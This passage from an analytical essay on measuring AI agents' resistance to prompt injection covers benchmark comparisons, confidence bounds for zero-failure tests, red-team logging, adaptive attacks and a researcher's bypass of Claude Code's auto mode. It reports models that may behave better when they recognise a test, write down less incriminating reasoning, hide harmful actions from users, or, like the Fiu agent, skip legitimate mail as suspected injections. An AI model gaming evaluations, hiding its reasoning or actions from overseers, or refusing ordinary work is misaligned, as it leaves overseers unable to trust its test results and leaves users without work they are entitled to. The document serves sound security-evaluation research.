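The September figure for Fable 5.1 describes a system of at least two models, because Claude Opus 4.8 answered as a fallback in 23% of the runs. The fallback made no visible difference in this test: 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, and 4 of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. In the coding test with the automated attacker, however, Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 0.56% per attempt in July to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of its requests. The fallback is the likely reason for the rise, since Claude Sonnet 5, which never falls back to another model,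 scored about 0.3% both times.

Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model work better on that model than on others. In July it had already warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models for this reason. Leaving these models out may not fully correct the comparison, because an attack developed on one Gemini model might transfer better to a newer Gemini than to a Claude or GPT model. A developer whose older models were popular targets could therefore still look worse than it should. Qwen 3.8 could look better than it should, because it wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where attackers had most of their success against Fable 5.1.

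Even testers who try to hold a setting equal can fail. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking because a default had changed, an error that nobody could have found from the scores alone. In the July computer-use results, Opus 5 seemed slightly harder to attack without thinking (0.39% of attempts succeeded) than with it (0.54%). In the September runs, with the label corrected, the rates were 3.57% without thinking and 0.18% with it, although those runs also included fallbacks.

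These results do not cover the latest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI has followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. A claim about the most robust model available would need results for both new models on the same version of the benchmark.

### When one system recognises the test

A test can treat two systems identically and still favour one of them, if that one notices more often that it is being tested and behaves better when it does. Suppose two agents both fall for 10% of attacks in real use and for none when they recognise a test. One recognises 20% of the test scenarios and the other 70%. The first scores 8% and the second 3%, although a customer would find them equally vulnerable. In general,

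score = r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

where r is the share of scenarios that the system recognises. The score matches real use only if r is close to zero or the two failure rates are nearly the same.

Anthropic found that suspicions of being tested appeared less often in text from Opus 5 than in text from Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. This broke a trend towards more frequent suspicion, and the company doesn't know why. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal representations during tests and found cases where they indicated that something was grading the model, although the model's text didn't mention it. The company also reports unwritten awareness of evaluations in Mythos 5.1. Counting written suspicions therefore gives only a lower limit on r, and a model with fewer of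 them might recognise tests just as often but write about it less.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. It measures "metagaming", meaning written reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publishing the system card, the company revised it to stress that it can measure only the metagaming a model writes out, and to name awareness of evaluations as a limit on its alignment results. In several tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved often and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but OpenAI also found that it controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. This makes it harder to rule out that Astra did better partly because it is better at being tested.

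It is unclear how much this affects the Gray Swan ranking. The worry is weaker for prompt injection than for tests of a model's honesty, because an agent that becomes suspicious of a strange instruction in an email is doing what its owner wants, whether it suspects an attack or a test. The bias arises only if the agent would have obeyed the same instruction in a real inbox. Testers could check for this by running the same attacks in more and less realistic scenarios. If one system's failure rate rises as the scenarios become more realistic and another's doesn't, the original comparison was unfair to the second system.

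### What a flawed test can still show

Someone could object that almost no comparison would meet these standards, and that buyers still have to choose. A shared test with known faults is better evidence than two vendors' marketing material, and an eightfold gap is unlikely to be an artefact of the test.

There is a good mathematical argument for part of this. If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both systems, subtracting one expected score from the other gives

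difference in scores = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in true rates)

If a judge labels a larger share of successful attacks than of failed ones as successful, and its error rates are the same for both systems, its errors shrink the gap between their scores but can't reverse their order. The order can reverse only if the error rates differ between the systems, and one can calculate how large that difference would have to be.

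In the July results, attackers given a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true rate for both were 3.1%, the judge would have had to miss more than nine in ten successful attacks on Opus 5 while catching every one on Sol, which is hard to believe. If the true rate for both were 0.2%, the judge would only have had to wrongly flag about 3% of Sol's harmless runs and none of Opus 5's. A careless judge could do that, but then 29 of every 31 successes recorded against Sol would be false, and anyone who read a few dozen of those transcripts would notice.

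A mismatch between two tests can strengthen a conclusion if it is known to work against the system that did better. Anthropic notes that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen against Opus 5 (2.0%). The estimands differ, as they did for the two jailbreak methods, but Opus 5 can't do worse with one attempt than with fifteen, so it would also beat Sol if both faced one attempt. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on and got 8.5%, while Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% without protections specific to prompt injection, on an almost identical number of attacks from the same contests. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' comparison fails because the 392 tries favoured the method that won.

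So the objection holds for the large gaps. The Claude models of mid-2026 resisted these attacks much better than GPT-5.6 did, and no plausible judging error could explain the difference.

When systems score close together, their ranking on one test doesn't necessarily hold on another. Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 on the July benchmark, at 2.0% against 5.9%, but in the same system card Sonnet 5 did better in the coding test and, without safeguards, in the browser test. In September the automated coding attacker had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. A stronger version reversed the order, with 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer choosing between two of these models needs results from the kind of work the agent will do, tested against the strongest attacker the buyer expects.

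## What does a test with no failures show?

Vendors like to publish test results in which an agent never fails. Suppose the office manager's firm plants malicious instructions in 100 inboxes and its email agent leaks nothing. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, and the firm needs to know by how much.

### The rule of three

If an agent leaks with probability p in each of n independent inboxes, the chance that it never leaks is (1 − p)^n. An agent that leaks in 1% of inboxes would get through 100 of them without a leak in 37% of tests, so the firm can't rule out that rate. An agent that leaks in 5% of inboxes would do so in only 0.6% of tests, so the firm can be fairly sure its agent leaks less often than that.

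The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence level. For 95% confidence, we set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 clean inboxes the bound is about 3%, and for 300 it is about 1%. An agent whose true rate equals the bound would have no failures in one test out of twenty. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

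Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, which were then new. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

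The bound covers only failures that the judge detects. If the firm's judge detects three out of four leaks, the bound for 100 inboxes with no detected leaks rises from 3% to 4%.

### How far should a clean result change a buyer's mind?

A bound says which rates a result rules out, but a buyer may also want to know how strongly the result favours a low rate over a high one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Let p₁ be a failure rate that would worry the buyer and p₀ a rate the buyer could accept. For a clean result in n independent trials,

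likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

The likelihood ratio for a test with no failures is the probability of that result at the worrying failure rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. The buyer multiplies their earlier odds on the worrying rate by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

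Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts with no failures, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The last column is for a buyer who thought the two rates equally likely before the test.

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate after the test |
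|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

If the failure rate were 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a test with none is strong evidence that the rate is lower. The buyer learns almost nothing about rates near 0.01%, because 520 prompts would probably produce no failures at such rates anyway.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in the same 520 prompts, and finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because more than one failure would be expected at the worrying rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the single failure is the stronger evidence, and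 it can at most double the odds that the worrying rate is the true one.

From the same formulas Kaur derives a table of the number of clean trials a developer needs for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds move towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
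| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds move by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds move by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rates at the top are those that worry the buyer, not measured rates. The third row uses the rule of three in reverse. For example, 3 divided by 1% is 300. The rows about odds again assume that the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. Comparing the worrying rate with a system that never fails would roughly halve the numbers in those rows, but that wouldn't help much with the rarest harms.

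The row a buyer needs depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the buyer starts with even odds that the system is safe, the test has to raise those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials without a failure for a worrying failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 items, enough for every claim in the 1% column. At 0.1% it supports only the bound and the doubling of the odds, and at lower rates only the bound. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical maximum, and even that many trials without a failure would not double the odds for a harm with a rate of 0.001%.

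### Comparing two systems takes many more trials

Showing that one system's failure rate is below 1% is much easier than showing that it is lower than another system's. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes about 3,679 trials per system, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula is

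n per system ≈ 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 6.18 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. The numbers grow quickly for rarer harms. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 37,000 trials per system.

With 520 prompts, the worse system would fail about five times and the better one about three, a gap that chance alone often produces. In Kaur's simulations, a test of this size detected the difference only 22.6% of the time.

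Researchers met the same problem with driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a fatality rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which matches the rule of three. RAND also calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

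Two tests with no failures are therefore weak evidence of which system is safer. Suppose vendor A reports no failures in 2,100 trials and vendor B reports none in 520. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.14% for A and 0.57% for B. These bounds differ only because A ran more trials, so B's agent may be safer even though A has better evidence.

Testers can compare two systems more precisely with the same number of trials by running both on the same scenarios and analysing the differences scenario by scenario, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. An unusually hard scenario then counts against both systems instead of only one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that this method can make a test several times more powerful. The method helps less when failures are very rare, because a scenario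 that both systems pass doesn't favour either of them.

### When trials aren't independent

The calculations so far assume independent trials. In practice, testers often write many prompts from one template, or run one scenario several times. If an agent resists one version of an attack, it will probably resist a close copy, so ten copies provide less information than ten unrelated attacks. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

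design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster of related trials, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, from 0 if the trials are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. In one of Kaur's examples, clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A suite of 520 such prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

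Repeated runs of a scenario add more information when an agent's failures are spread evenly across scenarios than when they are concentrated in a few. The invented system A failed on 1% of attempts in every scenario. The correlation between its runs of the same scenario is zero, so ten runs of one scenario give as much information as one run of each of ten new scenarios. System B failed half the time in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. Its correlation is about 0.49, so ten runs of one scenario give less information than two independent trials.

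Real models can look more like B. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At that median, ten runs would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs. Asking a judge again adds similarly little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts by the same model on the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts.

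Developers rarely publish enough information to make the correction. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers scored five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted failures by prompt. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate from the card what share of those responses was harmful.

The choice of unit can also change a bound without any new data. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false positives, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Dividing the same components into 54 smaller units lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the count of 54 as descriptive, which is correct if the smaller units aren't independent.

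### Claude Code's auto mode: 720 attempts, no successes

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, its combination of probes and an action-blocking classifier, would become the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen beforehand, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5.

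The upper bound for each model depends on how much the ten repeats add:

| Assumption about the repeats | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| As correlated as the median in Zhou and colleagues' programming test | about 94 | about 3% |
| Repeats add nothing | 72 | 4% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because prompt injection may behave differently from programming and, as Kaur warns, putting an effective sample size into the formula is an approximation. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures would have clustered.

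The bounds in the top and bottom rows apply to different sets of scenarios. If Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 attacks again, the 0.4% bound would apply to their average success rate, even if some scenarios are harder than others. For a given average, a test with no failures is most likely when every scenario has the same rate, so differences between scenarios only make the bound more conservative. The 4% bound applies to new scenarios of the same kind, however strongly the repeats are correlated. It assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent of each other, so the bound is higher if several of them are variations on one idea.

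The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a model with no protection would have had about an even chance of resisting all 720 attempts.

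Anthropic's browser test is better evidence for auto mode. Opus 5 had no failures across 129 scenarios with auto mode on, while The Decoder reports a 3.7% failure rate without it. At that rate, Opus 5 would have had less than a 1% chance of passing all 129, so the safeguards almost certainly made a difference.

Other results in Anthropic's announcement show that the classifier misses some dangerous actions. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures are compatible with zero successes in 720 because an attacker normally has to fool the model before the classifier matters, but they are a reason not to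 treat the zero as a measure of the classifier's own reliability.

Anthropic used the same scenarios to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's Auto-review mode, failed in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). If the attempts were independent, the difference between the products would be overwhelming evidence that Claude Code is more secure. But the 42 failures could have come from as few as five scenarios, each run ten times. If the two products were equally secure, Claude Code would do better in all five one time in 32, so that result would only be suggestive. If the failures were spread over 20 or 30 scenarios, the evidence would be very strong. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the results for each scenario. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by then.

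### An attack from outside the test

On August 26, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that attacks he designed succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small sample of runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four out of five. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and replied that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and not a security boundary. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, the company's position is that the behaviour is working as designed.

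With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Even 15% is far above the 4% bound from the Trajectory Labs test, so the two results may seem to contradict each other.

Both can be right, because they concern different attacks. A confidence bound applies to the population the testers sampled, here scenarios like the 72. If one of those scenarios had contained an attack that works 60% of the time, the attack would have failed in all ten runs only about once in 10,000 tests. So the suite almost certainly contained nothing like Rehberger's attack, and a bound on the average success rate across the suite doesn't limit the success rate of an attack outside it. Kaur points out that a kind of input can be almost absent from a test and very common in use, so a test with no failures bounds the failure rate in use only if someone can justify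 assuming that the two are alike. That assumption is especially hard to justify for attacks, because an attacker can look for cases the testers left out.

Willison (2026) later added a correction that explains part of the gap. A reader had pointed out that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. A suite of prompt injections wouldn't have included it, so Anthropic's statement about its 720 attempts stands. But the evidence never supported the broader remark by Anthropic's Cat Wu that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison had quoted that remark on August 8 and asked for more independent confirmation. The announcement was more careful, stating that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advising users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

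Tests of harmful requests have the same weakness. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known suites with that of 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the suites resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The suites therefore don't represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

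### Are such tests worth running?

Kaur assumed the failure rates because few have been published for current models, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The conclusions that today's suites are adequate at 1% and inadequate at 0.01% hold across the plausible range, but the exact percentages may not. The trial counts also assume that trials are approximately independent, and they are too low when trials are clustered. One of the eight suites measures excessive refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so putting all eight on one scale is a simplification. The counts are also for fixed prompts, and a failure found by a skilled attacker can matter far more than a failure on one prompt.

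There is also a partial way round the need for huge samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. To estimate such rare failures cheaply, they alter the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then sample from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by

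probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

In importance sampling, a failing answer that is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000.

A firm buying an agent usually can't use this method, because it needs access to the model's internal workings and exact output probabilities. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on single answers from a model, not on agents working through long tasks. The method estimates how often one request produces harm, so it can't find requests that nobody thought to include. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

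Kaur argues that safety tests remain informative despite problems like these, and that critics who call them close to worthless are overcorrecting. Kaur compares them with drug trials. After disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, regulators demanded larger and better-planned trials rather than giving up on trials. The argument is convincing for common failures. If a firm tests its email agent on 300 varied inboxes and nothing leaks, it has useful evidence that the leak rate is below 1% on inboxes of that kind. Supporting a limit of one leak in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 clean trials, so the firm would have to rely on other evidence, such as a send function that rejects unknown addresses.

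## What can red-team logs establish?

Rehberger found a way past auto mode because he went looking for one. Red-team logs are records of this kind of deliberate searching.

A reproduced failure proves that the failure is possible. If an attacker gets an office manager's agent to forward last month's messages to a stranger, and repeats it while the firm watches, then the agent can leak messages, however many tests it has passed. If the attackers find nothing, the agent may be secure, or the attackers may have been unskilled or rushed. Kaur expresses the difference with a likelihood ratio. If a red-teaming procedure reports a false failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail that way by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. A log with no failures barely changes those odds when the failure is rare.

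A failure recorded in a red-team log has to be reproduced because a model can respond differently to the same input. Gray Swan replayed successful attacks from its 2025 contest on the same models, and many didn't work a second time.

Showing that a system can fail rarely helps to rank it against another, though, since attackers beat all 13 models in that contest at least once. To compare systems, we need to know how hard attackers had to work to beat each one.

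### What a log has to record

| What to record | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Attackers' skill and access | An expert who can read the agent's replies will find more than a beginner who can't |
| Time and attempts | Ten failures in an afternoon and ten in a year are different results |
| Stopping rule | A team that stops at its first success records one failure against any system it can beat, however weak |
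| System version and settings | An update or a changed default can close a weakness or open one |
| Incentives | People try harder for a large prize, and choose the targets that pay best |
| Failures judged but rejected | A strict judge can throw out harm that a buyer would count |

The log also has to state what counts as one trial. This is easy to get wrong, and the mistake usually makes the system under test look safer than it is.

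### A campaign is one trial

Suppose an expert sends the email agent a hundred messages, writing each one after seeing what the last one did. Kaur counts this as one trial. The messages aren't independent, because if the expert's basic idea doesn't work on this agent, all hundred will probably fail. A second trial requires a new campaign, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

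The value of a failed campaign depends on two probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that such a campaign breaks an unsafe system. The other, q₀, is the chance that it breaks a safe one, where "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, so a good attacker may still succeed sometimes. The evidence from a failed campaign is

bits = log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The table shows the resulting odds for two kinds of campaign, assuming the buyer starts with even odds.

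| Breaks unsafe systems | Breaks safe systems | Bits if it fails | Probability of "unsafe" if it fails | Probability of "unsafe" if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 40% | 51% |

Both kinds of campaign are equally good at breaking unsafe systems, but only the first tells the buyer much. Five failed campaigns of the second kind provide 2.92 bits, still less than one of the first kind. Matching that one campaign with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them, if the worrying failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate half that. (Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and didn't measure them for any real team.)

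The last column shows why a red team with a high attack success rate isn't necessarily useful for comparisons. If a team breaks nearly everything it attacks, its success against one product gives little reason to prefer another.

### How to find out whether the attackers are any good

To estimate q₁, testers can use a positive control, a system they know is unsafe. The firm could remove the safeguards from a copy of its email agent, confirm that the copy leaks, and ask several fresh teams to attack it. The share of teams that succeed estimates q₁. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Readers need that figure to judge how strongly a failed campaign supports the claim that a system is safe.

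A small control leaves a lot of uncertainty about the red teams' success rate. If all ten teams break the unsafe copy, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failed campaign would provide 1.8 bits of evidence that the system is safe, assuming such teams break safe systems 10% of the time.

The second probability, q₀, is harder to measure because it requires a system that is known to be acceptable. Testers can use a deliberately high guess for q₀, which understates the evidence. There is no similarly easy remedy when the real product recognises that it is being tested and the control doesn't, in which case tests on the control will overstate how well the attackers do against the product.

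### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is the best-documented example of people attacking many models at once. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email or shopping sites, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. The published rates leave out four pilot scenarios.

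Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent was about to read, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action in its next turn. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The bound doesn't cover attacks over several turns.

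Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging when it seemed to work. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and the judges accepted 8,648. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts, the measure used in the published rates, or 12.8% of submissions.

By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

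Counting harmful actions that the agent did not hide changes the size of these gaps. An attack usually had to satisfy two judges: a program that checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a model that checked whether the agent hid this from the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 23.7% of the attempts where it took it, so its 0.5% rate implies it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If all harmful actions count, Gemini's rate is about eight times that of Opus 4.5, instead of seventeen times.

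The results are about models more than whole products, because Gray Swan asked developers to turn off any filters their services normally apply. It ran most models with thinking turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three that kept it on. This probably didn't cause Gemini's poor result, since thinking seemed to help Kimi K2 when Gray Swan tested it both ways.

### How stable was the ranking?

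The models' ranking changed little during the contest, but it depended on the kind of agent. Most models were weakest when using tools. Opus 4.5 was weakest when operating a computer, with a rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.6% for tool use. Gemini's rate was 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use. Without the computer-use scenarios, Gemini would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

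After the contest, Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, failing 2.5% of the time. Gemini failed 45% of the time but was no longer the worst, because Qwen3 VL failed 53% of the time and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51%. The order of the weakest models depended on which attacks Gray Swan counted.

Even Opus 4.5's lead depends on the choice of attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against it, compared with 344 against Gemini. When Gray Swan replayed those 44, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models and at least half the time on Opus 4.5. Someone who tested only with those attacks would not see Opus 4.5's lead. An earlier contest shows the effect of selection on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8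 million attacks on agents running 22 models, and just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. A set of attacks selected from that contest succeeded close to 100% of the time against every agent.

The published margins of error are also too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate for tool use as 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is reasonable only if the attempts were independent, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in a group of near-copies that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If each campaign counts as one trial, the contest had at most a few hundred trials, most of them small, and the absence of a handful of participants could have changed the results.

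*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's summary of the contest, reports that successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate. This shows that none of the models became harder to beat over the three weeks, but it doesn't show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses, since participants could reuse a working attack, with small changes, across scenarios.

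### Six thousand emails and no leak

A public challenge in February 2026 had the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email address to an assistant called Fiu, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and invited strangers to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. Fiu's only special protection was about fifteen lines of instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, and no leak. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) later put the total at 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

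If those emails had been as effective as the average Arena attack on Opus 4.5, about 30 would have worked. Opus 4.6 may be more robust than Opus 4.5, but there are other explanations. For example, the challenge used only one scenario, which may have been hard to attack. Opus 4.5 never failed in 24 of the Arena's 37 scenarios.

The attackers also had a harder job. According to the rules on the challenge's website (hackmyclaw, 2026), Fiu didn't reply to failed attempts, so attackers had almost nothing to learn from. The rules banned mass mailing, and the prize was only $1,000 even after sponsors raised it. Most people sent one-off attempts, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending twenty variations at once.

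Fiu also received unusual signs that it was under attack. It checked its mail only every few hours, so a careful attack would arrive in the same batch as many crude ones. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping messages as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An office manager's agent that skipped messages this readily would be hard to trick, but it might also ignore the supplier's emails.

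The challenge had no positive control either. Irarrázaval says he would like to try weaker models, which would show whether these attackers could have beaten any model. If 2,000 people had extracted the secret from an older model under the same rules, Fiu's record would be impressive. The result is good evidence that casual attackers can't easily get a secret out of such an agent by email, but weak evidence about skilled attackers. Willison takes it as a sign that developers' training against these attacks is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

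### When the attacker knows the defence

Fixed attacks can make a defence look far stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues chose and adapted an attack method for each defence and used a great deal of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text the model reads, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

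Those results show that the near-zero claims don't hold against determined attackers, but they can't be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues used different test suites for different defences and warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable. They also set no tight limit on the attacker's resources, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. A buyer might reasonably prefer a defence that takes a week to break over one that takes a minute, but these results don't distinguish between them.

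Adaptive attacks don't always make such a large difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate of the most effective attack on each of several defences for a small open model. These rates averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, since He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from those where the model was vulnerable.

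Attacks built for a new version of a model can also undo its apparent improvement over the previous one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the version before it. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best known attack. The model's resistance to known attacks was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attacks designed for it.

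### Does Progent hold up?

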